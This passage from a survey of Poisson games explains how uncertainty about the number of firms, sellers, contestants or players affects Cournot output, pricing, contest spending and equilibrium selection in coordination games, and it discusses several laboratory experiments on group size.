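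With one expected firm, the prospect of extra rivals outweighs the protection from losses, so firms produce less than a monopolist would. With two, output is lower in one equilibrium and higher in the other than when the number of firms is known. With three or more, output is higher in every equilibrium, and with 40 or more it is more than twice as high.

The number of equilibria increases overall with the expected number of firms, n, but it sometimes falls. There are three equilibria when n is 7, two when it is 7.5 and three again when it is 8.

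Without production costs, expected total output is eventually between 2.25 and 4 times what buyers would take for free as n grows. With 100 expected firms, even in the equilibrium with the lowest output, a firm has only about a 1 in 800 million chance of receiving a positive price. Its choice of output depends entirely on that chance, so even a tiny production cost would change it.

### Who gains

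Firms prefer equilibria with lower output, and consumers prefer those with higher output. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that firms always earn less than they would if the number of firms were known to be n. They also report, without giving a proof, that consumers gain in every equilibrium when n is at least 3. When the expected number of firms is three, consumer surplus is 0.308 in the equilibrium with lower output, compared with 0.281 in a market with exactly three firms.

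These gains are averages. In the lower-output equilibrium with five expected firms, consumers do better than in the known case unless three or fewer firms turn up, which happens 26.5 per cent of the time and leaves them worse off.

In this example, consumers gain less than firms lose, so total surplus falls. De Sinopoli and colleagues claim an increase in total surplus only when n is large enough. With ten expected firms, total surplus in the equilibrium with the lowest output is already very slightly higher than when the number of firms is known.

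The comparison with exactly five firms combines two changes, since the number of firms varies and firms do not know it. To isolate the effect of not knowing, suppose the number is still Poisson with a mean of five but all firms learn it before they produce. Expected consumer surplus is then 0.327 and a firm's expected profit is 0.0295. Consumers therefore benefit from the firms' ignorance, but the variation in numbers alone would make them slightly worse off.

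### Production costs

With a cost per unit, a firm loses money when too many rivals turn up, and can no longer disregard those cases. For any given n of at least 3, firms still produce more than in the known case if the cost is low enough. With higher costs, the result can reverse. For five expected firms:

| Cost per unit | Output per firm if the number is known | Output per firm in the Poisson equilibria |
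|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.230, 0.276 |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.120 |

At a cost of 0.05, only one equilibrium remains, and its output is 12 per cent higher than when firms know how many competitors they have. At 0.2, the effect of expecting an extra rival outweighs the protection from losses, and firms produce less.

For any fixed cost between 0 and 1, the ratio of output in the Poisson game to output in the known case approaches 1 as the expected number of firms grows. In a large market, the actual number of firms is almost certain to be within a few per cent of n. If all firms produced noticeably more than in the known case, the price would almost certainly be below cost, and each firm would do better to produce nothing. If they produced noticeably less, a firm could gain by producing more. The argument against producing more fails when costs are zero, because firms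 then lose nothing if the price is zero.

De Sinopoli and colleagues point out that producers of steel, cement, glass and coal often produce too much and may not know how many competitors they have. They cite a report of serious overproduction in these industries in China. This is weak evidence for the model because they do not test whether uncertainty about rivals causes the overproduction, and because these goods are expensive to make.

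### The shape of demand

A firm in a Poisson game expects n rivals whatever the demand curve, but its response depends on that curve. If the price were e^(−Q), for instance, it would approach zero as total output Q grew but never reach it. A firm with no costs would then maximize its profit by producing 1 unit, however much its rivals produced, so not knowing how many rivals it had would not affect its output.

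The high output and multiple equilibria in the Poisson–Cournot game arise because demand is linear but the price cannot fall below zero. Lagerlöf explains that when total output or demand is uncertain, the expected price falls steeply at first as output rises, then more gently because in some cases the price has already reached zero. Over part of this range, a firm may want to produce more when its rivals do, so high and low output can both be equilibria.

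Lagerlöf suggests that the floor could represent the price after selling costs, so it need not mean that firms give their products away. Firms would leave goods unsold if the price didn't cover those costs.

The Poisson distribution matters less. De Sinopoli and colleagues also analyse a pool of potential firms, each active independently with probability 1/2. With six potential firms, three are active on average, and an active firm expects 2.5 rivals. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each active firm produces 0.281, compared with 0.25 when exactly three firms are known to be active. With four potential firms, output is again lower in one equilibrium, and higher in the other, than when the number of active firms is known.

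The model assumes that all firms have the same costs and that none can enter or leave once the number of firms has been drawn. It also assumes that every firm knows the expected number of competitors, which may be hard to estimate in a new industry.

### Competing on price and spending to win

Firms can also compete by setting prices. When two or more identical firms know of each other, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price equals cost, a result known as the Bertrand paradox. Ritzberger (2009), in *Price competition with population uncertainty*, shows that firms that do not know how many competitors they have instead randomise their prices in equilibrium, and that their profits disappear only in a large market.

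Halevy and Milchtaich solve a version in which the number of sellers follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose that the expected number of sellers is two, they have no costs, and a single buyer will pay up to 1. A seller who asks for 1 makes a sale only if it has no competitors, which happens with probability 0.135, so its expected profit is 0.135. All prices used in equilibrium give the same expected profit, and they range from 0.135 to 1. About 65 per cent of sellers ask for less than half the maximum. Janssen and Rasmusen (1998), in *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty*, had found similar price variation among a fixed list of firms, each active with a known probability.

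In a contest, such as lobbying for a government contract, participants spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. In *Population uncertainty in contests*, Myerson and Wärneryd (2006) prove that total spending is lower when the number of participants is uncertain than when it is known and equal to the same average, provided there is certain to be at least one participant. A Poisson number can be zero, so it does not meet this condition. In *A note on Poisson contests*, Kahana and Klunover use environmental equivalence to obtain a similar result for Poisson numbers when the expected number of participants is at least two and returns to effort do not increase.

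For example, in a contest where each participant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, five known participants together spend 80 per cent of the value of the prize. If the number of participants is instead Poisson with a mean of five, they spend about 74 per cent on average. But *Complete rent dissipation when the number of rent seekers is uncertain* (Kahana and Klunover, 2016) shows that in some contests with a random number of participants, expected spending can equal the full value of the prize, leaving participants with no expected gain.

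## Coordination when the size of the group is uncertain (2008–2026)

In many situations an action becomes more attractive as more people choose it, as with joining a new online platform, taking part in a protest or withdrawing money from a shaky bank. Economists call such choices strategic complements. By contrast, a Cournot firm produces less when it expects its rivals to produce more. Games with strategic complements often have several equilibria, and the size of the group can affect which one people play.

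### The stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Each hunter can catch a hare alone or go after a stag, which takes more than one person. Suppose that a hare is worth 0.6, a share of the stag is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. With two hunters, both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. In a third equilibrium, each hunts the stag with probability 0.6. Both hunters are better off if they both hunt the stag, but a hunter who chooses the hare gets 0.6 whatever the other does.

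If the number of hunters is Poisson with a small enough mean n, only one equilibrium remains. By environmental equivalence, a hunter finds that at least one other hunter is present with probability 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is below 0.6 if n is less than 0.916. The hare is then the better choice even if all the others hunt the stag, so everyone hunts hares.

Miltiadis Makris used such games to model currency crises and innovation. In an early paper, *A Large Poisson Currency Crises Game*, he found a unique equilibrium consistent with sudden attacks on a currency. In *Complementarities and Macroeconomics* (2006, published in a journal in 2008), he showed that a Poisson game with strategic complements has only one equilibrium if the expected population is small enough.

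What counts as small depends on how many people the risky action requires. If a hunter needs ten companions to catch the stag, hunting hares is the only equilibrium until n reaches about 10.5. Above that, the problem of several equilibria returns.

### Noisy information about payoffs

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed another solution, which economists call global games. The players do not know the payoffs exactly, and each receives slightly different private information about them.

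Suppose there are two hunters and the value of a hare, h, varies from day to day. If h is above 1, a hare is better than a share of the stag. If h is below 0, a hare is worse than nothing, and a hunter would rather go after the stag even alone. If h is between 0 and 1 and the hunters know it, there can be one equilibrium in which both hunt the stag and another in which both hunt hares.

Now suppose each hunter has a private estimate of h with a tiny error. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 1 thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. Anyone with a higher estimate hunts hares, so her chance of company on the stag hunt is at most about 1/2. The stag is then worth at most about 1/2 to her and the hare about 1, so she hunts hares, and so does anyone with a slightly lower estimate. The same reasoning then applies to hunters with estimates just below theirs, and so on down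 to an estimate of 1/2. A similar argument starting from 0 shows that everyone with an estimate below 1/2 hunts the stag. Only one equilibrium remains, and in it the hunters choose hares when a hare is worth 0.6.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied this method to currency attacks in 1998. Experimental support for it is mixed. In *Strategic uncertainty and information structures in coordination games*, Trevino and Szkup (2017) found that when private information became very precise, players came close to the efficient equilibrium instead of the one the theory selects.

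### Comparing the two kinds of uncertainty

In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Ioannou and Makris (2019) compared the effects of an uncertain number of players with those of uncertain payoffs. They gave each of 220 students at the University of Southampton £12. A student could keep the money or pay £9 to register for a prize of £12.50, which the experimenters would pay only if at least 16 people registered. In a second version, the fee was £10 and the prize required 15 registrations. Each student decided once.

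The students played one of three games:

- In the common-knowledge game, they knew that there were 17 players and that the prize was £12.50.
- In the global game, they knew that there were 17 players, but the prize and the number of registrations required depended on an unknown number. Each student received a private hint that was within 5 of this number, which was in fact 25.
- In the Poisson game, they knew the prize, but the number of players was random with a mean of 17. A picture of a roulette wheel showed how likely each number from 8 to 26 was.

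The experiment took place online, so nobody could count the other players. With a known number of players, everyone registering is an equilibrium, and so is nobody registering. In the other two games, the only equilibrium outcome is that nobody registers. If everyone else in the Poisson game registers, a player has at least 15 others in the game with probability 0.719, so the expected prize is £8.99, a penny less than the fee. Ioannou and Makris chose such a close case to make the prediction harder to confirm.

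| Game | Registered (fee £9, 16 needed) | Registered (fee £10, 15 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 16 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| Global | 15 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Poisson | 2 of 40 | 2 of 44 |

Uncertainty about the number of players had a large effect, but uncertainty about the payoffs had almost none. Further sessions gave similar results. With a mean of 19 players, 5 of 94 people registered in the Poisson game, compared with 34 of 76 when the number was known. With a mean of four players, where success required everyone to register, 1 of 16 registered in the Poisson game, compared with 7 of 16 when the number was known.

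Ioannou and Makris also varied the number of registrations required while keeping the fee at £9:

| Registrations needed | Average prize in the Poisson game if everyone registers | Registered, Poisson | Registered, common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | £11.44 | 43% | 59% |
| 14 | £10.81 | 29% | 53% |
| 15 | £9.99 | 19% | 53% |
| 16 | £8.99 | 5% | 47% |
| 17 | £7.86 | 4% | 18% |
| 18 | £6.65 | 0% | 0% |

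In the Poisson game, universal registration is an equilibrium only when 15 or fewer registrations are required. The proportion of players who registered fell steadily as the prize became less likely, with no obvious break between 15 and 16. The players may have responded to the risk that too few people would turn up, without working out the equilibria. But except in the sessions that required 16 registrations, each figure for the Poisson game comes from only 14 to 23 people.

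The experiment also does not show that players held the beliefs that environmental equivalence prescribes. A player who mistakenly took the wheel's probabilities to describe the total number of players, including herself, would put the chance of success at 0.63 when 16 registrations were needed and, like a player with the correct beliefs, would keep her money.

Ioannou and Makris suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead. If the least sophisticated players mostly register, someone who thinks two steps ahead in the Poisson game already sees that there may be too few players and stays out. In the global game, a person may need to think three or more steps ahead to reach the same conclusion. But if the least sophisticated players' choices are more evenly spread, the same model predicts that nobody registers in either game, which does not fit the results of the global game.

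### The platform example

Makris's condition does not determine what happens in larger groups. In *Group size as selection device* (2026), De Sinopoli and colleagues use uncertainty about the expected number of players to select an equilibrium for groups of almost any size.

The main example is an online platform for conversation in a foreign language. The number of potential subscribers is Poisson with mean n. One in seven is an enthusiast who will subscribe, one in seven is a sceptic who will not, and the other five in seven are undecided. An undecided person gets 0.6 by staying out. Subscribing yields 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 otherwise.

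If all the undecided people subscribe, the expected number of subscribers is 6n/7, and the chance of finding company is 1 − e^(−6n/7). This equals 0.6 when n is 1.069. If only the enthusiasts subscribe, the chance is 1 − e^(−n/7), which equals 0.6 when n is 6.414. The number of equilibria therefore depends on n:

- Below 1.069, the only equilibrium is for undecided people to stay out.
- Between 1.069 and 6.414, there are three equilibria, in which they all stay out, all subscribe, or randomise.
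- Above 6.414, they all subscribe.

When n is 3, for example, subscribing is worth 0.35 to an undecided person if the others stay out and 0.92 if they subscribe. In the mixed equilibrium, each undecided person subscribes with probability 0.23.

In this mixed equilibrium, the expected number of subscribers must be 0.916 to keep undecided people indifferent, however large the group is. An undecided person is therefore less likely to subscribe when the group is larger, even though a larger group should make the platform more attractive.

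Each of the three equilibria is a stable set by itself, so the theory of stable sets does not help to choose among them. The two pure equilibria are strict, and in the mixed one players can offset small perturbations of average behaviour. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone will subscribe when n is 3, undecided people can lower their own probability of subscribing from 0.228 to 0.223 and remain indifferent.

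### Noisy information about the size of the group

De Sinopoli and colleagues therefore assume that n is unknown, which makes the model a kind of extended Poisson game. Nature draws n uniformly from a wide range, and each player receives a private signal drawn uniformly from within a small distance ε of n.

Players with very low signals stay out and those with very high signals subscribe, whatever the others do. Suppose that players with signals in between subscribe if their signal is above some cutoff. The decision of a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff then depends on how many of the others have higher signals.

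Let q be the probability that a given other player has a higher signal than she does. q rises from 0 when n is at the bottom of the range that fits her signal to 1 when n is at the top. Since she considers all values of n in this range equally likely, she also considers all values of q between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Now suppose there are y other undecided players. Each has a higher signal with probability q, which is like drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it falls below q. But q is itself random and comes from the same distribution as the y draws, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the y + 1 numbers. The number of others with higher signals is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to y, each with probability 1/(y + 1).

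As the noise shrinks to zero, y becomes Poisson with mean 5n/7. The player at the cutoff is alone on the platform if there are no enthusiasts and no undecided players with higher signals. The probability of this is

e^(−n/7) × the average of 1/(y + 1) = e^(−n/7) × (1 − e^(−5n/7)) / (5n/7)

She is indifferent if the product of the two factors is 0.4. At n = 2, the first factor is 0.751 and the second is 0.532, which gives a product of 0.400, so the threshold is about 2. Undecided people stay out if they expect a smaller group and subscribe if they expect a larger one.

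The derivation leaves out the evidence a player gets from taking part, which should lead her to weight each possible n in proportion to n. If her signal is 2 and ε is 0.1, the highest possible value, 2.1, becomes about 10 per cent more likely than the lowest, 1.9. The difference disappears as the noise approaches zero, so it does not affect the threshold.

### Why only one equilibrium remains

A player at the cutoff has the same beliefs about her rank among the others wherever the cutoff is. But she expects more enthusiasts and more undecided players when the cutoff is higher, so her payoff from subscribing rises with the cutoff and equals 0.6 at only one cutoff.

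Every equilibrium must have a single cutoff. In an equilibrium without one, everyone with a signal below some value a would stay out, everyone above some higher value b would subscribe, and behaviour in between would follow some other pattern. Players at a and b would both be indifferent. If everyone with a signal above a subscribed instead, subscribing would be at least as attractive at a, so a player at a cutoff of a would get at least 0.6 from subscribing. If everyone with a signal below b stayed out instead, subscribing would be no more attractive at b, so a player at a cutoff of b would get at most 0.6. This is impossible, because the payoff at the cutoff rises with the signal.

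Enthusiasts are essential to the argument because without them no signal is high enough to make subscribing the best choice regardless of what others do. But they can be extremely rare. If the proportion of enthusiasts shrinks to zero and 6/7 of people are undecided, the threshold approaches 2.6. Without noise, a group with no enthusiasts could stay off the platform however large it was.

The signals also have to be private. If the platform published an exact figure for n, everyone would know that everyone else knew it, and all three equilibria would return for values between 1.069 and 6.414.

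De Sinopoli and colleagues note that environmental equivalence connects their model to ordinary global games, which often have a continuum of players. In the continuum version, each person chooses whether they would subscribe, and then a Poisson number of people are selected to take part. Each person's payoff depends on the proportion of the continuum that would subscribe, because it determines the expected number of subscribers. For a given n, being selected doesn't change a person's beliefs about the other participants. The best choice for someone in the continuum is therefore also the best choice for a player in the finite game, and the usual step-by-step argument from global games applies.

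### What moves the threshold

With a unique equilibrium, one can ask how behaviour changes with the details of the game. De Sinopoli and colleagues vary the platform example in three ways:

| Version | Values of n with three equilibria | Threshold with noisy signals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.07 to 6.41 | 2.00 |
| Staying out is worth 0.7 | 1.40 to 8.43 | 2.71 |
| 2/7 enthusiasts, 4/7 undecided | 1.07 to 3.21 | 1.67 |
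| Two other subscribers needed | 2.36 to 14.16 | 4.44 |

The same reasoning has been applied to protests. If activists are certain to riot and a riot succeeds when enough people join, undecided protesters join when they expect a large crowd.

The effect reverses when success depends on how few people choose the safe action. In an example that De Sinopoli and colleagues take from Ehud Kalai, a prosecutor questions the suspected members of a conspiracy. A suspect who confesses gets 0. One who denies the crime gets 1 if nobody confesses and −5 if anyone does, so denying is better than confessing only if the chance that nobody else confesses is above 5/6.

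Suppose that one suspect in ten always confesses and the others decide strategically. If the strategic suspects all know the expected number of suspects, they can all deny in equilibrium as long as that number is no more than 1.82. If they instead receive slightly noisy signals of it, they confess as soon as they expect more than about 0.34 other suspects, so larger conspiracies are easier to break.

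### Experiments on group size

De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that their theory may explain why group size matters in coordination experiments. In most of these experiments, players know exactly how many others there are, so the results can test the predicted direction of the effect but not whether uncertainty about the number of players causes it. Ioannou and Makris made the number random but announced its mean. They also changed the required number of registrations whenever they changed the mean, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of group size.

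The experiment closest to the platform example is by Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*. Groups of 10 or 20 people chose whether to participate. A participant received €8 if at least t others participated and nothing otherwise. Someone who stayed out received €8 with a fixed probability of 0.5 or 0.75. Each of the 150 subjects made four decisions, with different values of t, without learning any results in between.

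When success required eight others, 90 per cent participated in groups of 20, compared with 37 per cent in groups of 10. The theory predicts this emboldening effect. Raising the value of staying out reduced participation at most thresholds, which is also consistent with the theory.

The uniform-rank argument gives a more precise prediction. In a group of 20, a player at the cutoff thinks the number of other participants is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19. The chance that at least t others participate is then 1 − t/20. Participation is selected if this chance is higher than the chance of winning by staying out.

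| Others needed, as a share of the group | Chance of success at the cutoff | Participated: 20 people, outside chance 0.5 | Participated: 10 people, outside chance 0.5 | Participated: 20 people, outside chance 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 90% | 93% | 82% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 72% | 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 43% | 37% | 29% |

The argument correctly implies that groups of 10 and 20 behave alike when both need the same share of their members to participate. But people participated much more often than it predicts. With an outside chance of 0.5, for example, it predicts that nobody will participate when 60 per cent of the group is needed, yet about 70 per cent did. One possible reason is that the computer selected participation by default, so people who wanted to stay out had to change the setting.

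Bank runs resemble the reversed version of the model, because withdrawals by others make it riskier to leave money in the bank. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to compare groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90. Over 50 rounds, 1,246 participants chose whether to withdraw a deposit of 1 or wait. Waiting returned 2 if everybody waited. In one version, early withdrawal returned up to 1.54, and waiting paid more only if fewer than 30 per cent withdrew. In another, early withdrawal returned up to 1.33, and the threshold was 50 per cent. Before each round, players saw a random forecast of many or few withdrawals, and they knew it was uninformative.

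| Early return | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 5 withdrew, 5 waited, 2 followed the forecasts | 8 withdrew |
| 1.33 | 6 waited | 4 waited |

Large groups therefore did worse when waiting was risky. Arifovic and colleagues checked seven theories of equilibrium selection, including one based on noisy payoffs, and none predicted a difference between the two group sizes.

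The model of De Sinopoli and colleagues does not directly explain the difference either. In the bank game, payoffs depend on the proportion of people who withdraw, whereas in the reversed model they depend on the number. Small and large groups also withdrew at similar rates in the first paid round, and diverged only as they reacted to earlier results. *Coordination Failure in Experimental Banks of Different Sizes* reports a similar pattern in an experiment with smaller banks. About 40 per cent withdrew at first in banks of every size, but the larger banks then moved towards a run. A model in which people choose once, using their beliefs about group size, cannot explain a gap that develops through experience.

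The minimum-effort game is closer to the example of the conspirators. Each player chooses how hard to work, and the lowest effort in the group determines how much the others' work is worth. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found that pairs could coordinate on high effort, while groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the lowest level. This agrees with the reversed model, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone who makes little effort.

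However, Weber showed in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that large groups can coordinate efficiently if they start small, grow gradually, and add newcomers who know the group's history. Groups of the same size can therefore reach different outcomes depending on how they formed, which the model leaves out.
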